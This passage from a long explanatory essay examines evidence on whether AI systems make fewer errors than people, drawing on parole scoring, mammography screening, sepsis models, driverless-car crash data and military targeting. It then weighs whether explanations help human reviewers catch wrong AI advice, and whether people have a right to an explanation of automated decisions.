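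The result might change if the hospital lowered the system's threshold. If the system then missed 20 people and raised 400 false alarms, it would be better than the doctors however the hospital weighed missed cases against false alarms. A comparison at a single threshold can therefore reflect the choice of threshold more than the quality of the system.

Whether the system makes fewer errors than the doctors also depends on how many patients are ill. In the table, the doctors miss 20% of ill people and raise false alarms about 5% of healthy ones, while the system's rates are 35% and 3%. Suppose both kept those rates in a hospital where 2,000 out of 10,000 patients were ill. The doctors would make about 800 errors and the system about 940, so the system would now make about 17% more.

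Finally, a claim that AI makes fewer errors than people has to specify which people. A system might beat a tired junior doctor but not a specialist, or one specialist but not two working together.

### Formulas against experts

The longest-running evidence in favour of machines began well before modern AI. In the 1920s the sociologist Ernest Burgess scored prisoners in Illinois on 21 facts, such as their age, type of offence and whether they had ever held a job. He counted each fact as 0 or 1 and added them up. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) describes how Burgess compared this score with the judgment of two prison psychiatrists on 1,000 men who came before the parole board.

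| | Correct among men they expected to keep parole | Correct among men they expected to violate it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First psychiatrist | 85% | 30% |
| Second psychiatrist | 80% | 51% |
| Burgess's score | 86% | 51% |

The score also made a prediction for everyone, whereas the psychiatrists could answer "uncertain".

The psychologist Paul Meehl collected studies like this in a 1954 book and kept looking for more throughout his career. He found that statistical formulas were seldom worse than experts and often much better. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, a 2000 review by Grove, Zald and colleagues of studies on health and behaviour, found formulas about 10% more accurate on average. According to Recht, the review covered 136 predictions. Formulas did clearly better in 46% of them, experts did clearly better in fewer than 6%, and the two came within about five percentage points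 of each other in the rest. In a 2006 review of 48 predictions, formulas did better in 52% and experts in 10%.

Recht thinks formulas win almost by definition, because researchers score predictions by their average success. Suppose 24 out of every 100 applicants with the same record default. A common measure, the Brier score, gives each prediction a penalty equal to the square of its distance from the outcome, which is 1 for a default and 0 for repayment. If a share $q$ of the group defaults and the prediction for each person is $p$, the average penalty is

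$$q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2=q(1-q)+(p-q)^2$$

The first term on the right is unavoidable for anyone who knows only the record. The second term is zero if the prediction is 24%, which a formula fitted to enough similar past borrowers will give.

The same equation shows why inconsistency makes estimates worse. If a loan officer estimates 10% for half of these applicants and 38% for the other half, depending on his mood, his average estimate is still 24%, but his average penalty rises from 0.182 to 0.202. Real experts vary too, including Burgess's two psychiatrists and the New York judges in the bail study.

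But the officer might have noticed something real. If 10% of the first half default and 38% of the second, his penalty falls to 0.163, and he beats the formula. Meehl accepted that experts can beat a formula this way. In his example, a professor goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg, and anyone who knows about the leg will predict better than the table. Meehl proposed counting how often an expert is right when he says a case is special, and ignoring him if he still does worse than the table.

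That seems fair for a bank, but it doesn't help with facts that turn up too rarely for anyone to count. Recht also stresses that Meehl's result covers only questions with a few possible answers and data that a machine can read. Formulas become less accurate as the population changes, and some medical risk scores stay in use unchanged for decades even though they stop working well within years.

### Mammograms

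Burgess's formula used facts that people had already written down. Newer systems can read images directly, and some of the best evidence on them comes from breast screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports on Sweden's MASAI trial, in which researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard screening, where two radiologists read each mammogram, or to AI-supported screening. In the AI-supported group, software first scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. Two radiologists read the mammograms that scored 10, and one read the rest. The radiologists could also use the software to help find cancers.

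The main measure was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening didn't detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last round.

| | With AI | Without AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

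The AusDoc headline overstates the first result. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher, so chance could easily explain the difference. The researchers had set out to show that AI-supported screening was not much worse, which they defined in advance as a rate no more than 20% higher, and the trial met that standard. AI support also reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44%, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

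The second row is stronger evidence of fewer errors, but it needs careful interpretation. The figures imply that screening found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, which fits the 29% increase that Lund University reports. That is about 1.4 more per 1,000, but the AI group had only 0.2 fewer interval cancers per 1,000. Finding some of the additional cancers a round later might have done no harm, and a few might never have caused any. However, detection improved for invasive cancers but not for in-situ cancers, which haven't spread into surrounding tissue and are more often harmless. This makes it less likely that the software was mostly finding cancers that didn't matter.

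MASAI is good evidence that one radiologist using this software can do the work of two on most mammograms. At least one radiologist read every mammogram, so the trial didn't test whether the software could work alone.

### When outsiders check a developer's figures

Hospitals began relying on a model for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, on much less evidence. The model estimated each patient's risk so that staff could start treatment early. Epic Systems, an American company that supplies hospitals with electronic patient records, released it in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

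Researchers usually rate sepsis prediction models by the chance that a patient who develops sepsis gets a higher score than one who doesn't. Random guessing would give 0.5. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* notes that Epic reported a range of 0.76 to 0.83 for its model, based on three sites. University of Michigan researchers tested the model on their own hospital's patients in 2021 and got 0.63, a result listed in *Transforming sepsis management*, a later review. Pooling three outside studies gave 0.65.

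One likely reason is that the model used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who has ordered antibiotics already suspects an infection, so a warning based on the order comes too late to help much.

Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using data on their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. The new version scored between 0.82 and 0.92, better than the first at every site and in line with Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86. As of August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the new version, but more than 100 still used the old one.

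Even the new version raises many false alarms. At a threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. That threshold was a score of 14 at one site and 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's setting could miss far more patients or overwhelm its staff with alerts. The study left out 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases because they began in the first hour, before a blood count was available, when the model's scores are unreliable.

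A model's measured accuracy can depend heavily on what researchers count. The sepsis model recalculates its score every 15 minutes, so researchers can check whether it flagged the right patients at any point during their hospital stay, or whether each score was right at the time. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* found that the same model scored 0.86 by the first method and 0.62 by the second, with about 24 false alerts for every true one. A hospital deciding whom to put on a watchlist might reasonably use the first figure, but the second is closer to what a nurse experiences.

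None of these numbers shows that the model makes fewer errors than doctors. Wong and colleagues found that its correct warnings typically came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before doctors first acted on a suspicion of sepsis, which is promising, but they didn't measure whether the warnings saved lives. They also counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics, so their data leave out patients whose sepsis doctors never noticed, for whom a warning would be most valuable.

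Some vendors claim much higher accuracy than independent tests find. Workado advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate, and said it had developed the tool using a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries. According to National Law Review, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) found that the tool was only 53% accurate on general-purpose text in independent testing. The FTC has since approved a final order that bars the company from advertising the accuracy of such products unless it has competent and reliable evidence.

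The difference would matter a great deal to a student whose teacher used the tool. Suppose AI wrote 100 out of 1,000 essays, and the detector is equally accurate on both kinds. At 98% accuracy, it flags 98 AI essays and 18 human-written ones, so about one accusation in six is false. At 53%, it flags 53 AI essays and 423 human-written ones, so almost nine accusations in ten are false.

### Driving and the 94% figure

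Advocates of self-driving cars have often said that human error causes 94% of crashes, which suggests that removing the driver would prevent nearly all of them. The figure comes from a survey by the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which covered 5,470 crashes between 2005 and 2007, according to Autocar. Investigators gave each crash a "critical reason" and assigned that reason to the driver in 94% of cases.

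The critical reason is often the last failure in a chain of events. NHTSA warned that it isn't "intended to be interpreted as the cause of the crash" (Streetsblog, *The 94% Error*, 2020). If a driver brakes too late at a badly lit junction on a wet road, the critical reason may be the late braking, even though better lighting would also have prevented the crash. Older studies produced similar numbers with different definitions. Stanford CIS (2013) lists a British study that gave human error or impairment as the main contributory factor in 95% of crashes, and an American study in which driver behaviour "caused or contributed to" 99%.

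NHTSA didn't follow its own warning. According to Vice, its website called the 94% figure a "critical and tragic fact" on a page about the benefits of automated vehicles. Jennifer Homendy, who chaired the separate federal board that investigates transport accidents, campaigned against the figure, and NHTSA removed it. She told Streetsblog (2022) that her investigators also look at the vehicle, the road and the regulator's oversight.

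Even an accurate figure for how many crashes human error causes couldn't show that software drives better. Human drivers also prevent crashes, which nobody counts. Software would avoid some of their mistakes but make others, so comparing the two requires measuring how often each crashes.

### What driverless cars' crash records show

Crash records for driverless cars are hard to compare with those for human drivers. American companies had to report even trivial incidents involving driverless cars until the rules changed in 2025, while people leave about half of their crashes unreported. To deal with this, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read the companies' reports. They narrowed 1,692 records from 2021 to 2024 down to 736 separate crashes on public roads with the automation switched on. They then asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash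 to the police, ignoring the cost of the cars' sensors, and judged that 22% might have been reported.

The researchers could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, because other operators don't publish enough mileage data. Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles without a driver. Their crash rate was 68% below that of human drivers in the same areas, who would have had roughly 200 such crashes over that distance. The judgments about what people would report are subjective, but even if the researchers had counted twice as many Waymo crashes, the rate would still have been about 36% lower than the human rate.

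*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a summary by IIHS, the insurers' institute that ran the study, reports that Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. It was 4% higher in Austin, where there was little data. Injury crashes were 81% less frequent overall. Waymo's cars ran into the back of other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, and other drivers ran into the back of Waymo's cars 40% less often, which makes it hard to argue that Waymo's cars merely shift crashes onto the people behind them.

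According to Waymo's own comparison, which covered 271.3 million driverless miles by June 2026, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than an average human driver would have had on similar streets, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths (about 3 instead of 58). Waymo has an obvious interest in the result, but the insurers' independent figure for injury crashes is almost the same.

These comparisons still have limits:

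- The insurers' study left out interstates and freeways, where Waymo didn't yet operate without a driver. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that these roads account for 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes.
- Waymo's cars often drive empty, so a crash has fewer people in it to hurt.
- The average human driver includes drunk and exhausted people, and people in old cars. Someone who is sober and careful may get less of a safety benefit from switching.
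- Americans suffer a little over one road death per 100 million miles, so the record is too short to say much about deaths.

Older cars seem to explain very little of why human drivers have more injury claims than Waymo. In a study of insurance claims summarised in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of the newest cars.

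There is now strong evidence that one company's cars crash less often than human drivers on city streets, but this is weak evidence about other companies' cars. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) covers every driverless operator that files reports, but it lacks mileage data, so it can compare only the types of crash, not how often they happen. Cruise, once a competitor of Waymo, shut down its driverless programme after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had hit.

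### One mistake, many times

A low average error rate can hide a mistake that a system makes repeatedly. American drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights. Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that its cars would sometimes stop for such a bus and then drive on before the lights stopped flashing. Austin's school district recorded 19 violations, including one while a student was crossing the road.

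When cars share software, one incident is evidence about the whole fleet, whereas police can't learn anything about other drivers in Atlanta from one human driver doing the same thing in Austin. When NHTSA opened its investigation in October 2025, it knew that Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, and it concluded that earlier incidents of the same kind were very likely. Schools in Atlanta did record six.

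Shared software also lets a company correct every car at once, which nobody can do with human drivers. Waymo updated its whole fleet in November 2025 and formally recalled 3,067 vehicles the next month. But most of the known incidents happened after the update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), and in November 2026 NHTSA began examining whether the remedy had worked. Waymo issued other recalls that year, including one for cars that could drive into standing water on faster roads and another that covered nearly 3,900 vehicles, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*.

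The school-bus problem would barely show up in the crash statistics, because a car that passes a stopped bus usually hits nobody. A comparison based on traffic violations or near misses might be less favourable to Waymo or more favourable, since people break traffic laws constantly, mostly without anyone recording it.

Second opinions are less useful when they repeat the same mistakes, as with lenders that share a model. Suppose each doctor misses one in five cases of an illness, independently of other doctors. If every patient sees two doctors, both will miss only 4% of cases. Suppose a diagnostic system also misses one in five cases, but always the same ones, such as patients with an unusual form of the illness. If every patient goes to two hospitals that use the system, both will still miss 20% of cases.

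Doctors' errors aren't fully independent either, since many doctors learned from the same textbooks. But few individual officials could repeat one error hundreds of thousands of times, as Robodebt did.

### Military targeting

Outsiders can seldom tell whether AI makes fewer errors than people in war. Armed forces use software to find vehicles in aerial images and to pick out people as possible targets, but they rarely publish error rates, and a strike may destroy the evidence of who was there.

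The few public figures mostly come from journalists. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that soldiers in one American army corps could correctly identify a tank about 84% of the time, while the Pentagon's Maven software was right about 60% of the time, and less than 30% in snow. The software was much faster. The figures don't include how often the soldiers or the software mistook something else for a tank, which is the error that matters most to civilians.

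The same year, the magazine +972 reported that Israel's military had used a system called Lavender to mark as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. Its sources, Israeli intelligence officers, said a manual check of several hundred names had found the system right about 90% of the time. The military denied using AI to identify militants.

If the officers' figure is accurate and applies to everyone on the list, the system wrongly marked about 3,700 people. But the figure isn't a full error rate, because it leaves out bystanders whom a strike on a correctly identified person would kill, and it depends on the checkers' intelligence files, which may have been wrong. The report also gave no comparable figure for analysts working without the software, so it doesn't show whether Lavender made more or fewer mistakes than those analysts would have.

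## Whether explanations help people catch wrong decisions

Institutions that know their software makes mistakes often have a person check its output. For example, a loan officer can overrule a model's suggested refusal, and a doctor can reject a suggested diagnosis. Current policies rely heavily on this safeguard, according to *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, although research hasn't yet established when it works. Explanations are supposed to help reviewers notice bad recommendations by showing why the system made them. In most experiments so far, however, explanations have done little to improve reviewers' accuracy and have seldom protected them from wrong advice.

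### Following good advice and rejecting bad advice

Appropriate reliance means following a system's advice when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) notes that people often accept wrong advice (over-reliance) and reject correct advice (under-reliance). One cause of over-reliance is automation bias, which *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance* describes as giving automated suggestions too much weight, sometimes despite contrary evidence or one's own correct judgment.

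Average accuracy can hide over-reliance. Suppose a loan officer reviews 1,000 recommendations to approve or refuse, of which 800 are right. The bank then starts attaching an explanation to each one.

| | Officer follows the advice | Officer overrides it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Advice is right (800 cases) | 680 before, 760 after | 120 before, 40 after |
| Advice is wrong (200 cases) | 100 before, 140 after | 100 before, 60 after |

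The officer made 680 + 100 = 780 correct decisions before the change and makes 760 + 60 = 820 after it, so accuracy rises from 78% to 82%. But the officer now follows wrong advice 70% of the time instead of 50%. For an applicant whom the model wrongly refuses, the chance that the officer corrects the refusal falls from 50% to 30%.

In general, if a share $a$ of the advice is right, and the reviewer follows right advice at rate $r$ and wrong advice at rate $w$, then

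$$\text{accuracy}=a\,r+(1-a)(1-w)$$

With $a=0.8$, a one-percentage-point rise in $r$ offsets a four-point rise in $w$. If the system is right 95% of the time, the same rise in $r$ offsets a 19-point rise in $w$. So the more accurate the system, the more over-reliance can go unnoticed in an average. To find out whether reviewers catch mistakes, researchers have to report separately how reviewers respond to wrong advice.

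### Diagnosing skin cancer

In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024), Chanda, Hauser and colleagues asked 116 clinicians to tell melanomas from harmless moles in three rounds. The clinicians worked alone in the first round, saw the software's diagnosis in the second, and saw both the diagnosis and an explanation in the third. The explanation named visible features that dermatologists use, such as black dots at the edge of a mole, and outlined them on the image.

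Clinicians' balanced accuracy (the average of the share of melanomas and the share of moles they diagnosed correctly) rose from 66.2% to 72.3% when they saw the software's diagnosis. With explanations it reached 73.2%, a further gain that could easily be due to chance. Yet the explanations raised clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses by about 12% and their trust in the software by about 18%. When the software was wrong, clinicians agreed with it 63% of the time without explanations and 67.9% with them. That increase could also be due to chance, so it doesn't prove that explanations increased over-reliance, but there is no sign that they reduced it.

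A later experiment did find a gain in accuracy. Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, tested an improved version on 76 dermatologists while tracking their eye movements. Balanced accuracy was 79.9% with the AI's diagnosis alone and 82.7% with explanations. Each dermatologist judged 16 images, so the gain was slightly less than one extra correct diagnosis for every two dermatologists. Thirty-four of them improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. Among the 25 who used a dedicated eye-tracking device instead of a webcam, the gain was not statistically significant, perhaps because the group was small.

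The researchers suggest several reasons why the second experiment went better. The earlier software listed every feature it detected, including doubtful ones, while the newer version showed only the one it was most confident about. The newer version also made more accurate diagnoses, and the dermatologists no longer had to rate their confidence and trust after each image. It may also have helped that they always saw the images without explanations first, which gave them a second look at each one. The researchers think this mattered little, because doctors in other studies were poor at recognising medical images they had seen before.

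The eye tracking also showed that dermatologists examined an image more closely when they disagreed with the software. With explanations, their gaze settled on an average of 23 points when they disagreed and 17 when they agreed. Disagreement seems to prompt reviewers to check, but they don't get that prompt when they make the same mistake as the software.

### Deliberately wrong advice

A good system makes few mistakes, so an ordinary experiment yields little evidence about how people handle them. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) solved this by deliberately building faulty models. They recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states, who judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused each patient's breathing to fail. Everyone saw some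 cases without AI, some with a standard model and some with a biased one. The researchers randomly chose who would also see explanations.

Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows how much each kind of advice changed that figure, in percentage points.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

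The explanations were heatmaps, which highlight the parts of a chest X-ray that most influenced the model. Malcom and Smith, in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, describe one biased model that gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. Its heatmaps highlighted irrelevant signs of age, such as low bone density, but clinicians mostly failed to act on this evidence of the fault. The difference of about two points between clinicians' results with and without explanations of the biased advice could be due to chance. Even at the favourable end of the 95% confidence interval, clinicians who saw the biased advice with explanations did 4.9 points worse than they did with no AI.

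A smaller experiment suggests that explanations can create doubt without leading people to the right answer. In *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* (Sümer, Huber and colleagues, 2025), 31 medical geneticists looked for signs of genetic syndromes in photographs of children's faces. Eighteen received only the software's predictions, and 13 also received maps of the parts of the face the software had relied on. When the prediction was wrong, accuracy fell by about 21 percentage points in both groups, but the geneticists who saw the maps lost more confidence.

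Studies of people without medical training have had mixed results. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension*, explanations reduced mistakes in reading radiology reports even when the AI was wrong, apparently because they prompted people to monitor their own thinking. In *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, people judged whether two photographs showed the same face. Some of them saw both the software's verdict and its rating of how similar the faces were. Seeing the rating made people rely on the software more overall but didn't help them detect its mistakes.

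### Which advice doctors accept

In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, Yi, Chae and colleagues (2026) recorded what doctors did each time they disagreed with the software. Three professors and ten residents diagnosed 100 images, then diagnosed them again three months later with AI predictions but no explanations. For the main diagnosis, which had three possible answers, the software was right about 95 of the images.

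The doctors' first diagnosis differed from the software's in 499 of 1,300 readings. The published totals imply the following split.

| | Doctor accepted the AI's answer | Doctor rejected it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI was right | 379 | 55 to 71 |
| AI was wrong | 16 | 33 to 49 |

The right-hand column contains ranges because a doctor could reject one wrong answer and choose another wrong one. In these disagreements, doctors rejected good advice (under-reliance) at least three times as often as they accepted bad advice (automation bias), although automation bias gets more attention.

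Accuracy rose from 78.7% to 89.7% for the professors, from 65.0% to 93.8% for the senior residents and from 54.4% to 86.6% for the junior residents. Every group would have done even better by always accepting the software's answer. Experience made doctors better at overriding the software, but even the professors reached the correct diagnosis in only 11 of the 26 cases where they rejected its answer, compared with 8 of 48 for the junior residents.

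With AI support, doctors corrected 384 of their earlier errors and got wrong 46 diagnoses they had previously got right. In 33 of those 46, the doctor's first diagnosis had matched the AI's, so the AI's advice can't explain the change. Yi and colleagues attribute these cases to the doctors' own inconsistency over three months. Chance and learning presumably account for some of the 384 corrections too. The study used only images on which two specialists had agreed, which probably excluded many of the hard cases where a doctor's second opinion would be most useful.

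### Influence where nobody knows the right answer

Some decisions have no agreed right answer, but researchers can still measure how far advice changes what reviewers decide. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) gave 86 intensive-care doctors 16 sepsis cases each and asked them to prescribe doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure. For some patients, the doctors had no extra information. For others, they saw what colleagues had prescribed, an AI's suggested doses, or those doses with a list of the features that most influenced the AI's suggestion.

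The AI's suggestion shifted the doctors' fluid doses by an average of 90 millilitres an hour on its own and 85 with an explanation. The explanation therefore didn't increase the suggestion's influence, and doctors' ratings of how useful the explanations were didn't predict whether they followed the advice. Several doctors commented that the features listed in the explanations made no physiological sense. Because experts disagree about the best doses, the experiment can't show whether the AI's influence would have helped patients.

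In another experiment, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) tested whether arbitrary differences between equally good models affect human reviewers' decisions (*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*). They worked with a selective American university that received 19,545 applications. They trained two models to predict admission from the university's past decisions, one on one year of data and the other on two. The models were about equally accurate, but they gave 73.2% of applicants different scores on a scale from 1 to 10. For each applicant, the researchers randomly chose which model's score the admissions officers would see.

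For an applicant $i$ with two different scores, let $H_i$ be the higher and $L_i$ the lower, and let $Y_i$ be 1 if the university admits the applicant and 0 if it doesn't. Lee and colleagues define algorithmic sensitivity as the average effect of showing the higher score:

$$\text{AS}=\mathbb{E}\bigl[Y_i(H_i)-Y_i(L_i)\bigr]$$

The university admitted about 4.4% of these applicants when officers saw the higher score and 4.0% when they saw the lower one, a difference of 0.42 percentage points that was not statistically significant. This is reassuring for applicants who fear that an arbitrary choice of model will decide whether they are admitted, but the data can't rule out an effect of one percentage point. At these admission rates, an effect of that size would raise an applicant's chances by about a quarter.

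The result also doesn't show that the officers relied on the scores appropriately, because officers who ignored the scores would have produced the same result. Applicants with higher scores got in more often, but strong applicants would have high scores and good chances of getting in even if no one looked at the scores.

The setting probably made the scores easy to disregard. The university used them to help officers decide where to focus, and no score automatically admitted or eliminated anyone. Officers also read recommendation letters, which were not among the models' inputs. The intensive-care doctors, by contrast, were given a short case on a screen and a specific dose.

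### What happens when researchers combine the studies

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the best-known meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies. It covered 106 experiments, according to MIT Sloan, and compared people working with AI against whichever of the two did better alone. The combination did worse on average, and explanations didn't change this. The standard is demanding, since the ear doctors improved greatly with AI but would still count as a failure because the software alone did better. Combinations tended to succeed when people were better than the AI to begin with.

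A newer meta-analysis, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026), combined results from 27 articles with 7,706 participants. People who received advice with explanations did only slightly better than people who received the advice alone. Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains, so the true benefit may be smaller than the average across studies.

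Explanations may work better when people find out afterwards whether they were right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, re-analysed the 74 studies in the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues and found that only ten gave participants such feedback. With explanations but no feedback, people and AI together did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. With both explanations and feedback, they did 0.30 standard deviations better, although that estimate rests on 24 results and its margin of error includes zero. No study had randomly varied the feedback, so other differences between the studies could explain the pattern.

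If feedback matters, lending is a difficult case, because loan officers wait a long time to learn whether a borrower repays and never learn whether a refused applicant would have. A bank could train its officers on old loans with known outcomes, showing them the model's advice and explanation for each loan and then immediately the result.

### Why the results differ

The type of explanation may account for some of the disagreement between experiments. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. In several of them, similar past cases or named medical features were associated with both better decisions and better opinions of the software. Heatmaps and other attributions more often improved only the opinions. This pattern fits the results for the melanoma software,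 which named medical features, and the biased pneumonia models, which came with heatmaps. But the first melanoma experiment found no clear gain either, and Haag found no significant difference between attributions, counterfactuals and examples.

*AI Knows Best?* describes research in which most participants who saw a correct decision with a flawed explanation tried to reconcile the two instead of doubting the decision. They were more likely to question the AI when a visual explanation and a written one contradicted each other. This suggests that a bank might do better to show officers two independent explanations of a refusal than a single polished one.

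The evidence is mixed on whether people with more expertise gain more from explanations. In the 2024 melanoma study, clinicians with more experience examining skin images gained slightly more, and accuracy fell most among a group who rarely examined such images. The 2025 study found no such relationship, but it measured experience in years of practice rather than how often people did the task.

Checking advice also takes effort, and a loan officer with two hundred files a day is unlikely to check many explanations carefully. *Engaging with AI* (2025) argues that people weigh the effort of evaluating a suggestion against the likely benefit, and may accept it uncritically if the effort seems too great. The intensive-care doctors spent about 83 seconds on a case with an explanation and 79 on one without, so they can't have examined the explanations for long. In the ear study, half the readings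 took three seconds or less. None of these experiments varied how much time people had, so they can't show how much a slower review would help.

How much an explanation helps a reviewer catch wrong decisions may depend most on whether the reviewer can check the advice against information the system didn't use. A model treats identical records alike, so no explanation of it can help a loan officer tell apart two applicants whose records are identical. But an explanation can direct the officer to a fact worth checking. If it names two missed payments, the officer can look at the bank statements and may discover that the missed payments belong to someone else, or that the applicant was in hospital at the time.

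Lee and colleagues describe a study of child-welfare hotlines in which staff were less likely to follow a risk score when it was mistaken, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. The staff probably knew things about the families that the score didn't reflect. *From model failure to system harm* cites work on what clinicians need for meaningful oversight, including enough knowledge, mental space, authority to decide and a real opportunity to intervene. But reviewers with that authority can also make decisions worse. Lee and colleagues also report that judges in Kentucky could override a default recommendation based on risk scores, and that they more often overrode it to set harsher bail conditions for Black defendants than for comparable white defendants.

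## What a person needs in order to contest a decision

When a reviewer misses a mistake, the person it affects may be the only one with a reason to look for it. An applicant who is refused a loan knows things the bank doesn't, such as which payments they actually missed, but often can't tell what the bank counted against them. Philosophers disagree about whether the bank owes the applicant an explanation. Even an explanation may not be enough to get the refusal reversed.

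### The argument for a right to explanation

Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, argues that people have a moral right to explanations from powerful institutions. One of her examples is Washington, D.C., which in 2009 introduced a complex, proprietary model to rate schoolteachers and help decide whom to fire. Teachers who lost their jobs could find no one to tell them why. Her argument has roughly five steps:

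1. A limit on what decision makers may do is a right if it protects an important and widely shared interest from a real threat, protects it better than the alternatives would, and has a cost that nobody could reasonably reject.
2. People have such an interest in "informed self-advocacy". They need to be able to influence the rules they live under, plan their lives around those rules, and get mistakes corrected.
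3. Opaque institutions threaten this interest, whether the opacity comes from software or from bureaucracy.
4. Explanations protect the interest better than other kinds of information.
5. Institutions can provide explanations at a tolerable cost.

The interest matters most where people can't easily avoid an institution, such as a court or benefits agency. Vredenburgh also includes private companies that distribute goods people can hardly do without, which for many people include credit.

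She works out what an explanation should contain by asking what people need it for. To plan, they need to know the rules and what generally helps people to meet them. To influence the rules or correct a mistake, they need a short justification that gives the rules and the main reasons for them. The bank would have to tell the refused applicant that it turns down people with more than a 20% chance of default, why it chose that limit, why it treats missed payments as a warning sign, and what tends to make people more likely to repay. It wouldn't have to describe how the model calculated the 24%.

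A person can sometimes contest a decision with evidence of wrongdoing and no explanation. In 2012 and 2013, Kyle Behm applied for several low-skilled service jobs that required a personality test, and every employer rejected him. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint without getting an explanation. Vredenburgh argues that people still need explanations, because most people in Behm's position have no lawyer in the family and wouldn't have recognised the score as a possible sign of discrimination. Similarly, someone who learns that an employer rejected them over a credit score may not know that the employer treats the score as a measure of trustworthiness, let alone that this is doubtful. Vredenburgh's argument seems right, but the case also suggests that Behm needed a lawyer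 at least as much as an explanation.

### Whether such a right asks too much

A useful explanation has to be true and understandable. A short one may leave out what mattered, while a full one may be useless to anyone who can't afford an expert. Writing a different one for each person would cost too much. Vredenburgh proposes that institutions describe their rules in general terms and provide free experts who help people use them. When Indiana automated its welfare applications, some people were turned down and the only reason on their denial notices was "failure to cooperate". Before that, they could have phoned a caseworker to find out which document or signature was missing. An expert who sees many cases can also notice patterns that no single applicant could.

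This solution depends on finding general rules that describe the system accurately. For complex models, Vredenburgh relies partly on fitting a simpler model to the complex one's outputs, and she considers such explanations inexpensive to produce. Rudin's objection applies here, because nobody can tell which cases the simpler model gets wrong. Vredenburgh accepts that some systems may have no simple and accurate description. She would prohibit institutions from using such systems to impose serious harms, or to decide who gets something people are entitled to, if those affected have no chance to learn how to meet the rules. She would allow vaguer explanations of decisions about other benefits.

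Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, doubts that institutions owe people this much. Nobody demanded explanations from bank managers or actuaries, so a right to explanation would require an overhaul of banking, medicine, policing and much else. Taylor accepts that this difficulty doesn't refute the right, but thinks the case for it must be very strong to justify the burden. Taylor also argues that it may be impossible to find out which factors made a difference in a very complex system, and that software has no reasons of its own to give.

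The last two points have limited force against Vredenburgh. Anyone who can run the bank's model can check whether a higher income would have changed the result, however complex the model is. She also wants reasons from the bank, not from its software. Taylor responds that companies often hide their reasons too, but a right to explanation would stop that. The burden on institutions is a more serious problem. Vredenburgh answers that employers and public agencies already have to give reasons for many decisions, and they seem to manage.

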